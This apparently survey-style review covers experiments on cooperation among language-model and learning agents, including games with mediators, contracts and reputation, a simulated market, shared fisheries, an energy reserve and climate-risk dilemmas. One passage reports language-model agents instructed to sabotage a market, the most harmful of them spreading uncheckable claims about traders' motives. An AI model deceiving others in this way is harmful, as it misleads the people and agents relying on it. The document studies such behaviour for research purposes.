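Average earnings fell from 7% to 2% of the possible gain when nothing was added, as the more cooperative GPT-4o lost its share. They rose to 99% with repetition and to almost 100% with mediators or contracts. The procedure needs payoffs for fixed match-ups, so it could not cover reputation, where partners keep changing.

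Exploiters can lose ground in the public goods game with contracts. At first, Qwen earned an average of 1.78 points, while Claude earned 0.85, which is less than the 1 point each would get if everyone defected. These averages varied a lot between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice. In one of their examples from this game, Qwen began as the second-highest earner and ended as the second-lowest after the population changed.

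Willis and colleagues found the opposite in large groups without an institution, where copying successful users spread selfishness. An institution can make cooperative agents the successful ones. The models don't learn in this procedure, however, and the average rises because models that use the arrangement badly become rare. That helps only if people can choose their agents and do switch. The figures for an equal mix are a better guide for a group that can't choose its members.

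### Why reputation did so little

Reputation worked poorly from the first round because agents had no records yet. In that round, all the models except Gemini free-rode or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Later partners saw records of those choices, and when a partner had just defected, agents defected against them 80% to 100% of the time.

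Under reputation, agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, so they had little reason to build a good record. Agents mentioned uncertainty about what others intended in 58% of their decisions under this arrangement.

Agents using reputation did worse when they had more information about their partners' past behavior. They did better under basic reputation than under extended reputation, even though the extended records show whether a partner had a good reason for defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, shortening the history from three rounds to two raised average payoffs from 1.41 to 1.49 under basic reputation and from 1.36 to 1.54 under extended reputation. Under basic reputation, payoffs also rose when the chance of another round fell, although a lower chance weakens the incentive to cooperate.

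Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models handle long histories badly. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, Llama 4 Scout cooperated 100% of the time with no history, 0.2% with one round of history, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated almost every time, however long the history was.

People also cooperate less when their partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. But most of the language models in that study stayed highly cooperative in both cases.

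The poor results also depend on the kind of reputation system. Agents saw only lists of past actions, and each had to judge the others on its own, with no agreed rule about what counts as good conduct. They could not choose their partners or explain a refusal, whereas the agents of Zhu and colleagues could explain theirs when they gossiped.

### Why weaker models did not delegate

The models differed more clearly with mediators than with any other arrangement. Claude and both versions of Gemini recovered more than 85% of the possible gain with a mediator, while Qwen recovered 58% and GPT-4o 24%. Neither GPT-4o nor Qwen consistently delegated to the mediator that had won the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one option was best whatever the others did, but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

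Contracts were easier for these models because, once everyone has signed, an agent only has to compare its payoffs from each action. To see the benefit of using a mediator, an agent must work out what the mediator will do for each number of users and how many others will use it. Contracts still confused GPT-4o and Qwen in Stag Hunt, which the researchers added as a check, and were the only arrangement that did not solve that game for them.

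The weaker models also wrote worse designs. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators would have made delegating an equilibrium, but the share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. The vote removed much of the problem because a group needs only one good design. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

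### A market with sanctions and a regulator

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) includes peer punishment and a sanctioning authority, neither of which Tewolde and colleagues tested. Its simulated market has 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent can make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. In a trade, an agent can deliver what it promised or take its partner's goods and give nothing back. The agents trade with seven to nine neighbours, remember how each partner behaved and can send private or public messages.

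The researchers ran eight versions of the market for 200 rounds each. From round 51 they added programs that always cheat, until these made up 16 of 34 traders. The table shows the average total earnings of the honest agents.

| Arrangement | How it works | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Mediators | A neutral program carries out trades for agents that delegate | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores and can cut or request links | 1,352 |
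| Regulator | A program warns, fines and then suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Nothing added | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Pairs sign agreements with a penalty of 6 for breach | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Court | Victims pay 1 to file a complaint | 852 |
| Peer punishment | Agents pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 685 |

As Tewolde and colleagues also found, mediators worked well and reputation scores alone achieved little. Scores were more useful when agents could also change partners, as defenders of reputation would expect. The regulator did only slightly better than messages alone, but it produced the most equal earnings.

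Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame for the failure of peer punishment, can't be the only cause. Agents that left all punishment to others would have earned about as much as agents with messages only. But even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, agents with messages only earned 318 and those with peer punishment earned 189. The agents with peer punishment must have lost earnings through the punishments themselves or by trading less. Like some of the models Teo tested, they may have punished the wrong agents.

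The two studies have conflicting results on contracts. One reason is that the market agents had to propose, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal, whereas agents in the games of Tewolde and colleagues signed once and the payments followed automatically. With contracts, the market agents completed 2,717 trades in total, compared with 12,563 with messages only, and they broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due.

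Contracts also had less room to increase cooperation in the market. Even with only messages, agents could remember cheats, refuse to trade with them and warn others, so cooperation never collapsed. The two studies therefore measured the benefit of contracts against very different levels of cooperation without them.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. A later test gives some idea of how much results can vary. In the market with mediators, they replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage it. With the first set of instructions, honest agents earned 14% more than before. Ng and Shen think these saboteurs accidentally helped trade, but chance could also explain the increase. The most harmful of the six sets of instructions lowered earnings by 13.3%. Those saboteurs cited real trades and added claims about the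 traders' motives that nobody could check. Mediators led changing partners by only 15%, so that result is weaker evidence than the much larger losses with peer punishment.

### Enforcement at no cost

In both studies, the mediator was free, always available and certain to follow its plan. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, contract payments were just as reliable. In the equal mix of models, agents recovered 80% of the possible gain with contracts and 59% with repetition, so a fee of more than about 21% of that gain would make contracts worse than repetition. After the models that earned more had spread, agents recovered nearly all of the possible gain under all three arrangements, so even a small fee would make repetition the better choice.

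The small games also favour contracts. They have at most four actions, all visible, so an agent can set a price for everything another might do, and incomplete contracts never arise. Ng and Shen cite a 2026 proof by Huang and colleagues that, when contracts are incomplete, no mechanism can fully close the gap between what selfish agents achieve and what is best for the group.

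## Does cooperation survive when resources run short?

In most of these comparisons, the players could not use up what they were playing for. A shared fishery, by contrast, can be depleted, and the same rules must then apply to a smaller stock. A shortage can also make cooperation harder, because an agent that takes less may not have enough to survive.

Whether cooperation survives depends partly on whether the shortage is avoidable, meaning that the stock could still support everyone if each member showed restraint. In an unavoidable shortage, there is too little for all members however carefully they use the stock.

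For example, five agents in a fishery like the one in GovSim each need 7 tons of fish a round, or 35 tons in total. The remaining fish double after each catch, so the group can sustainably take half the fish in a full lake.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | What five agents need | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | +15 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | −2.5 |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | −7 |

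Suppose five agents each take the 7 tons they need from a full lake of 56 tons. The remaining 21 tons double to 42. After the next catch, 7 tons remain and double to 14, which is enough for only two agents. Four agents could fish the same lake indefinitely, because they would take 28 tons and the remaining 28 would double back to 56.

A fine for overfishing can prevent an avoidable shortage. If there would be too few fish even without overfishing, the fine can enforce whatever limit the group agrees on, but someone will still not have enough to eat.

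### Learners that ran down their own supply

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a shortage that agents could avoid. The agents collected apples, which, as in Harvest, never grow back in a patch that has been picked bare. Each agent learned from its own reward, using Q-learning with a neural network. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. Firing took time but did not directly change anyone's reward.

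The researchers measured four properties of the group. Efficiency is how many apples the agents collect, and peace is how rarely they are out of the game because of the beam. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples. In an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 500 if they collect apples at a steady rate, but 250 if they do so only in the first half. Equality for N agents with total rewards R₁, …, R_N is

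1 − (Σ |R_i − R_j|) / (2N × Σ R_i),

where the first sum runs over every ordered pair of agents. If two agents collect 10 and 30 apples, equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. If they collect 20 each, it is 1.

In the first of three training phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and left plenty of apples. In the second, they became so good at harvesting that they stripped the patches halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

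From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to fire the beam at each other, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. This always kept some agents out of the game, so fewer were harvesting and the apples could regrow, even though the agents had not learned restraint. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable.

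In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, because no one else would take what it left. It also collected more apples than the others. Inequality rose on maps where walls made it easier to keep others out.

### An energy reserve that agents could have kept

Those learners did not know at first that apples could run out. Language models can read that a stock is limited, but they may still overuse it. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run four households that share an energy reserve.

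Each of the four households has 7.25 kilowatt-hours of surplus energy by day and needs 10 at night, so together they are 11 kilowatt-hours short. They can store their surplus, give some of it to the reserve, request energy from the reserve or reduce their use. The utility grid supplies whatever is still missing.

The reserve also refills by itself. In each round it gains

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in it, K is its capacity and r is the rate of renewal. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full, at r × K/4. With a capacity of 60 and r = 0.611, the most it can gain is 9.17. The households want 11, so each would have to take a little under half a kilowatt-hour less per night to keep the reserve stable.

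Each group had four copies of the same model and played 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took. They were told to keep their own electricity supply going. They were also told that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but they were not asked to preserve it.

The researchers checked that the shortage was avoidable by having a program search for a single policy that would give the four households the best total service. The program counted each kilowatt-hour from the grid as a loss of 1 and each kilowatt-hour of reduced use as a loss of 0.5, with a discount factor γ of 0.95 per round. Under this policy, the reserve was at least half full at the end of every night.

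The table shows how far the agents fell short of that. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half its current capacity, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Demand compared with the largest possible refill | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
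| 120% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

At 120%, the reserve became almost empty in 29 of 30 runs. Because of their earlier use, the households got at least 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the game.

Selfishness alone does not explain this. The researchers also calculated what would happen if each household cared only about its own service. Selfish households still preserved the reserve with γ = 0.95, but with γ = 0.90 they depleted it about as badly as the agents did. The difference compounds, so a loss ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of a present loss at 0.95 but only 35% at 0.90.

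However, the agents may not have been impatient, because an agent that misunderstands how the reserve refills would behave in much the same way. The benchmarks show that the households could have kept the reserve going, but they do not establish the best possible play because they allow only policies that give, reduce and request fixed fractions.

More reasoning helped only one of the three models, Gemini. At 120%, its gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10, while the gaps for GPT and Grok did not change significantly.

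### A tax on irrigation

The households had no institution that could limit their use. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tax for a similar problem on the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. In this simulation, nine households decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Those upstream take water first, and the rest flows to the fields downstream and to a lake that has fish.

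In one version, a program calculated equilibrium choices for pairs of neighbouring households. Without a tax, the six of the nine households furthest downstream were in debt within ten years. With a tax that rose with the amount of irrigation, all nine prospered for the full hundred years, and even the poorest ended with a larger budget (4,042) than the richest household had without the tax (3,310). Shi and colleagues describe these budgets as income from farming and fishing, so the figures may not subtract the tax households paid.

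When language models made the choices without a tax, at least one household ended in debt for each of the three models tested, despite instructions to be altruistic. No language model faced the tax, and the response to it was calculated. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a well-set tax can prevent an avoidable shortage if households respond to incentives, but it does not show that language models would respond this way.

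### Laws that agents write themselves

The designers set the tax in that simulation. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm let language-model agents make their own laws. His simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, uses the fishery from the worked example and lasts up to twelve rounds.

After each catch, the five agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, take back fish caught above the limit, move fish between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary that includes its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round until the agents repeal it.

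An agent starves if its catch and savings total less than 7 tons. A run succeeds if the group lasts all twelve rounds and nobody starves. Members whom the others vote out do not count as starved, so a group can succeed by removing some of its members.

Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Each model played five runs in every condition, always with copies of itself. The lake started at 100 tons in all three versions.

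| Lake's capacity | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. The difference in the first row has a p-value of 0.035, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.21. The effect also varied between models. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four in five runs, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

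Laws made no significant difference in the two shrinking lakes. The only group with laws that succeeded at a capacity of 56 removed four of its five members.

### Why groups rejected removal

When the lake can feed only four members, voting one out early would save the rest. Agents often proposed removals but hardly ever approved them. The table covers all 2,171 proposals from the three lakes.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
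|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Sharing fish or savings | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal that names a member in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that may happen later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Almost all removal laws set a general criterion, and the agent that proposed a law learned who would be removed only when the simulation tested it. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own removal laws 85% of the time when they removed another agent, but 3% of the time when they removed the model itself.

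Self-interest is only part of the explanation, because in the smallest lake even agents that would have stayed voted for a removal only 18% of the time. Many of these laws would also have removed more agents than necessary. Of the 118 that named members for removal, 91 would have removed at least two, although a full lake can feed four. Some groups had already overfished and could feed fewer, but rejecting a harsh law was not always a mistake.

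To test the effect of the ballot itself, Rehm took one law from a run and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. A version that removed a named agent immediately got 8% of votes in favour, and one that removed the agent only if the stock later fell to 10 tons or less got 55%. When Rehm changed both versions to protect the agent instead, approval was 60% for the immediate version and 63% for the conditional one.

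Most voters understood the delayed law. About two thirds of those who saw a summary mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Showing them the full code lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap between them. A follow-up separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the name:

| When the removal happens | Agent named | Agent not named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 9% | 15% |
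| Only if the stock falls to 10 tons or less | 33% | 55% |

Delaying the removal affected approval more than naming the agent to be removed. Naming the agent reduced approval of a delayed removal by 39 percentage points when the voter was the one named, but by only about 6 points when it was another agent.

Rehm treats this as evidence that the form of a ballot can decide the outcome. But the two versions also differ in substance, because a delayed removal may never happen. In his simulations, groups passed 66 delayed-removal laws, and a removal followed only 24 of them. An agent may reasonably accept a small risk of removal but reject a removal that is certain.

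The delayed law would also come too late, because a stock of 10 tons can sustain a catch of only 5, which is less than even one agent needs. So the agents were much more willing to approve a removal once it could no longer save the fishery. Among groups that actually removed a member, all seven that first did so in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until the second half of the game. Groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

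### Do the institutions fail, or do the agents vote badly?

If bad voting is the main problem, better voters should succeed more often under the same rules. Rehm tested this in the smallest lake by letting the models reason at length before they decided. The success rate rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and groups passed 30% of all removal laws instead of 3%.

All eleven successful groups had removed members, which supports the view that voting was part of the problem. However, reasoning may also have improved the agents' fishing, because groups caught more than the sustainable amount in 35% of rounds, down from 58%. Extended reasoning also did not help every model. Groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 10.4 rounds on average without it and only 2.8 with it.

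Another test removed the vote and let one agent pass laws alone. This ruler enacted every removal law that reached it, but only 15% of runs succeeded, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Voters' reluctance was no longer an obstacle, but the ruler still planned poorly. Agents also made far fewer proposals under a ruler than under majority voting (131 compared with 631), so the test changed more than who decided.

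The lake that shrinks to 65 tons is stronger evidence that voting against removals was not the only problem, because this lake could feed everyone without anyone leaving. While its capacity was falling, it could yield 22.5 tons more than the agents needed, exactly enough to cover a shortfall of 2.5 tons in each of the remaining nine rounds. Yet only 5% of groups succeeded, with or without laws, and groups overfished in more than half of all rounds. They had no room for error, since they needed to save the whole surplus, but the failure was one of planning and saving, like that of the households with the energy reserve.

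These results do not show that institutions themselves fail under scarcity. The irrigation tax worked in an avoidable shortage, but only for simulated households that responded exactly as theory predicts. Rehm's agents had to design suitable rules, agree on them in time and follow a plan over many rounds, and most groups failed at one or more of these tasks.

Whether voting against removal is a mistake also depends on what the group values. A member may think it wrong to sacrifice someone who has broken no rule. In a separate set of votes on a law that removed one named agent, adding a note that removal required a documented offence and a prior warning lowered support for removing a peer by 28 percentage points, compared with only 10 points for a note that the removed agent would not survive.

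The votes do not seem to reflect a settled view on sacrifice, either. With no added note, agents in the smallest lake accepted their own removal 34% of the time. The rate rose to 91% when a note praised sacrifice and promised it would be rewarded, and fell to 2.5% when a note told them to put their own survival first. A group that relies on such votes could get opposite results from the same agents, depending on who writes the instructions.

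### What a reserve can do that a sanction cannot

Sanctions can change who gets the fish or stop agents from taking too many, but they cannot increase the sustainable catch. If five agents divide a sustainable catch of 28 tons equally, each gets 5.6 tons, less than the 7 tons each needs, and they all starve. If the catch is divided unequally, at most four can get 7 tons. However well the group enforces its rules, it must accept one of these outcomes or overfish.

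Another option is a reserve. With 7 extra tons a round, the group can feed all five members and still leave enough fish in the lake. In Rehm's smallest lake, sustainable catches over twelve rounds total about 380 tons, including the larger catches at the start. Five agents need 420 tons, so a reserve of about 40 tons would cover the difference.

Rehm tested this by starting the treasury with a reserve of 100 tons. Success rose to 27.5%, the same rate as with extended reasoning, but groups kept more of their members. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five. With the reserve, groups that lasted twelve rounds, including those in which someone had starved, ended with about four members on average, compared with about two with extended reasoning. Removal laws made up 6% of proposals with the reserve and 23% without it.

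The reserve fish stayed in the treasury until the agents passed a law to distribute them. All five Qwen 3.5 Flash groups succeeded, as did three of the five groups for each of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3. No group from the other five models succeeded, even though these groups began with more than twice what they needed to cover the shortage.

The agents also received these fish without having to set any aside. A real group would have to fill its reserve in good years, and each member would gain by leaving that to the others. The group would then have to stop members from emptying the reserve too soon. The households in the energy study could draw on their reserve whenever they liked, and they drained it. A reserve therefore needs rules for contributions and withdrawals, and sanctions can help enforce both.

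Insurance can help without a large stock when members fall short at different times. Suppose five fishers each need 7 tons of fish per round. In each round, four of them catch 8 tons each, while the fifth has a broken boat and catches only 4. If each of the four gives up 0.75 tons, the fifth has 7 tons and the others have 7.25 each. They have a reason to agree to this in advance if any boat might break next. But if the whole lake shrinks, everyone falls short in the same round and nobody has any to spare. The group then needs fish it saved earlier or help from outside.

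## Does cooperation hold when the danger is shared and uncertain?

The users of a shrinking fishery can watch the stock fall, but other shared dangers either happen or don't. For example, households behind a flood bank may have to raise it by a metre before winter, and raising it by half a metre would protect none of them. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a laboratory game for studying such cases.

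Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool and then sees what the others put in. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep their remaining units. If it falls short, all six lose their remaining units with probability p. Nobody gets anything back from the pool in either case. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

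### When paying is worthwhile

Suppose the other five players pay 20 each. The sixth can do the same and keep 20 for certain. If it pays less, the group misses the target, so its best alternative is to pay nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying the equal share is at least as good if

20 ≥ 40 × (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least one half.

If the other five players pay nothing, a single player can't reach the target even by paying all 40 of its units. Any payment reduces its savings and leaves the risk unchanged, so everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium for every p below 1.

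With a 90% risk, each player can expect to keep 20 if all pay their share and 4 if nobody pays. With a 10% risk, each can expect to keep 20 if all pay and 36 if nobody does, so the group does best by paying nothing. When the risk is below one half, then, the game is not a social dilemma, and a group that misses the target has not necessarily failed to cooperate.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, prove that in every other equilibrium the group pays exactly 120 and no player pays more than 40 × p. With a 90% risk that limit is 36, so the division can be very unequal. For example, five players could pay 24 each while the sixth pays nothing. Each of the five would keep 16, far more than the 4 it could expect if it stopped paying. So players who agree that the target is worth reaching can still disagree about who should pay.

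### What groups of people did

Milinski and colleagues gave students 40 euros each to play with, in ten groups at each of three risk levels. Five groups reached the target at 90% risk, one at 50% and none at 10%. Groups therefore cooperated more when the risk was higher, as theory predicts. But half of the groups facing a 90% risk still missed the target, even though reaching it would have left each member much better off.

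In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), 240 students played a version of the game with a 50% risk. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it contributed 2 euros per round on behalf of each player. In the unequal groups, it contributed 4 euros per round for half of the players, which left these "poor" players with 28 euros, and nothing for the "rich" players, who kept 40. Some groups could also make non-binding announcements, at two points in the game, about how much they intended to contribute.

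| Starting position | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The equal groups without pledges did better than Milinski and colleagues' groups at the same risk, possibly because of the forced payments. After paying 6 euros, a player has 34 left and can expect to keep 17 by stopping or 20 by completing their share. At the start of the original game, the two choices have the same expected value.

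Inequality removes that advantage for the poor. If everyone pays 2 euros in each remaining round, a poor player ends with 14 euros, the same amount they can expect if they pay nothing more. Poor players gain from reaching the target only if the rich pay more than they do. In the successful unequal groups, the rich did pay more in those rounds, and rich and poor players each paid about 20 euros in total. In the groups that failed, the rich paid an average of 12.83 euros and the poor 18.17. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, an experiment in which players started with between 20 and 60 euros, also found that the effort was divided unfairly.

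Pledges could help even though nobody had to keep them. A player who believes the others' pledges has a reason to honor its own, because the group may miss the target without its contribution. In a public goods game, by contrast, a player who promises to give still gains by keeping its tokens. The equal groups pledged an average of 29.6 euros for the last three rounds and paid 30. With only ten groups in each version, though, even the rise from two successes to six could be due to chance (p = 0.085 in a one-sided test).

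*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on committed free-riders.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these players knew exactly how much they needed to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to pay to prevent it.

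Uncertainty about the target can remove a player's incentive to pay. Suppose players have a 90% risk of losing their savings if the pool misses its target, the pool holds 118 units, and a player with 20 units left can make the final payment. If the target is known to be 120, paying 2 raises the player's expected savings from 2 to 18. Now suppose the pool holds 120, but the target could be any even number from 62 to 180 with equal probability. Paying another 2 units has only a one in sixty chance of determining whether the pool reaches the target, and it lowers the player's expected savings from 11 to about 10.2.

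If the other five also have 20 units left, the same payment raises their expected savings by 0.3 each, or 1.5 in total. The payment costs the payer about 0.8 but still benefits the group, as in an ordinary public goods game. Players have an incentive to pay when they know the threshold, because each payment is decisive, and uncertainty about the threshold removes that incentive.

### Learners who face different risks

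Players may also face different levels of risk. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, using 200 simple reinforcement-learning agents that played in random groups of six. Each agent could contribute a tenth of its savings or nothing, and a group was safe if at least three members contributed. If a group failed, each member faced its own probability of losing 70% of its remaining savings.

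Half of the agents faced a higher risk than the other half. When the average risk was 50%, groups reached the target less often as the gap between the two halves widened. High-risk agents contributed more, but not enough to make up for low-risk agents contributing less. The steepest drop in success came when half of the agents were certain to suffer the loss and the other half faced no risk.

A model that gave everyone the average risk of 50% would hide these differences, and all 200 agents would appear to face a problem that half of them don't have. With these payoffs, an agent whose own risk is below about 9% does better if nobody contributes than if everybody does. Even if every threatened agent always contributed, about a third of random groups would fail, because they would contain fewer than three threatened agents.

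The average risk can be a good guide. When each half's risk was only 10 percentage points from the average, the difference had little or no effect at average risks of 30% or more. It did have an effect at an average of 10%, where one half faced a 20% risk and the other half faced none.

The learners also did not follow self-interest exactly. Any one of them could have gained by contributing less while the others kept their contributions the same. Merhej and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily discover this in a large population, where many agents change at once. Inexact learning may therefore have helped the group, although it did not solve the problem of unequal risk.

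The paper proposes contracts as a remedy for selfish agents but does not test them. A simple example suggests contracts could work. Suppose a group has two agents who are certain to lose 70% of their savings and four who are safe. The two at risk can contribute themselves and split the cost of paying a third agent to contribute. Each of the two would then spend 15% of its savings in total, or slightly more if the third agent wants a profit.

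### Language models that hardly respond to the risk

Huynh and colleagues tested five language models in the original game, over 3,950 games in total. The models could see every past payment but could not talk. In the basic version, six copies of one model played together at eleven risk levels from 0% to 100%.

With no risk, players keep their savings whether or not they reach the target, so any payment is a waste. The table compares average payments in that case with those at positive risk. It also shows the results when the researchers used more neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The last column covers all eleven risk levels.

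| Model | Paid at 10% and 90% risk | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told its goal | Games that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Four of the models paid close to the equal share at every positive risk level, whereas people paid enough to reach the target only when the risk was high. A very cautious player might pay even at a 10% risk in order to keep 20 for certain. But four of the five models paid even when there was no risk, which caution cannot justify.

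The basic instructions said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split. Removing the hints did not lower any model's payments, and most models still paid at zero risk after the word "must" was replaced. The stated goal made a larger difference, so some agents may have paid because they thought their task was to reach the target rather than because they misunderstood the payoffs.

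Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its payments to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk and the equal share at 10%. All three models mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked separately whether paying or keeping would earn more, but knowing the answer did not change how they played.

The success rates in the table are also a poor measure of how well the groups did. Grok's groups always reached the target, but they kept paying long after the pool was full and lost 80% of what they could have kept. Players in Qwen's groups typically paid 2 units each for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the group one round of payments short. At a 90% risk of losing everything, a player who does this can expect to keep only 2.2 of their remaining 22 units.

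### Play with unfamiliar partners

Six copies of a model that always contributes 2 will look like skilled cooperators, even though they ignore each other's choices. To test whether the models were responding to each other, Huynh and colleagues placed each one with five simple programs. These programs always contributed 0, 2 or 4, or copied the group's recent average.

The model should pay nothing if the other five pay nothing, because it can't reach the target alone, or if they all pay 4, because they will reach it without the model. If its partners pay 2, it should pay nothing when the risk is below one half and 20 units when the risk is above it. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best choice was to pay the equal share, which they tended to do anyway.

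Early payments are not necessarily mistakes, because an agent needs time to work out what its partners are doing. Payments are harder to justify once they can no longer change the outcome. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid little or nothing after that point, while Qwen and Grok paid between 8 and 16 units. Some of these late payments may be due to poor arithmetic, because the game didn't display the running total.

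An exact equal split can easily fail in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because nobody covered Qwen's missing payment in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents could cover the shortfall because they tended to pay more than they needed to. A single Grok agent was also enough for most groups to reach the target when the other five agents were Qwen.

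A small surplus would protect a group from such failures, but it is hard for self-interested players to maintain because each gains by paying 2 units less if everyone else is reliable. Most models paid less when they played with more Grok agents. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 10.5 units when the other five players were Grok.

### Which model spreads depends on whom users can see

Huynh and colleagues then simulated users who copy better-earning models, as Willis and colleagues had done with much larger groups. Huynh's team kept every group at six members and varied the total number of agents in the population.

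Within one group, a player who contributes less always keeps more, unless a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose five Gemini agents each contribute 20 units and one Qwen agent contributes 18, so that the group just misses the target. If the risk of disaster is then 90%, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2 each. Everyone would have kept about 20 if Qwen had contributed 2 more, but a population of six has no other group to compare with, so Qwen is still the top earner.

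Selection in a population of six favoured Qwen. With a 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random. In a population of 30, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk, because users could see agents in successful groups earning far more than Qwen did in failed ones. The shift from Qwen to Gemini happened with as few as seven or eight agents.

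When the risk was low, Qwen spread in both populations, although its groups were far from the best result, in which everyone pays nothing. Gemini's advantage also disappeared when payoffs only weakly influenced copying, and the winner could change when the researchers left out one of the five models. The study covers only one model from each of five developers, and the versions of Qwen and Grok did not use extended reasoning. Selection can reward reliable cooperators here, but the result depends on which other models are available to copy.

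### What a threshold changes for sanctions

In the public goods game with four players, a free-rider gains 12 tokens whatever the others do, so a fine always has to exceed 12 to deter free-riding. In the collective-risk dilemma, the gain from free-riding depends on how much the others pay. The table shows what a player can expect to gain by paying nothing instead of 20.

| Total paid by the other five | Gain with a 90% risk | Gain with a 10% risk |
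|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 | 2 | 18 |
| 100 | −16 | 16 |
| 120 or more | 20 | 20 |

When the risk is high, a fine of slightly more than 2 units makes paying the better choice in a failing group. Once the others have paid 100, the player needs no fine, because the danger is reason enough to pay. The fine is mainly needed to get the group to that point. A fine above 20 would also push players to pay after the target was safe, which helps nobody.

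With a 10% risk, the fine would have to exceed 18 units, and the group would be worse off because each player would give up 20 units to avoid an expected loss of 4. An authority therefore needs to judge the risk correctly before it enforces anything.
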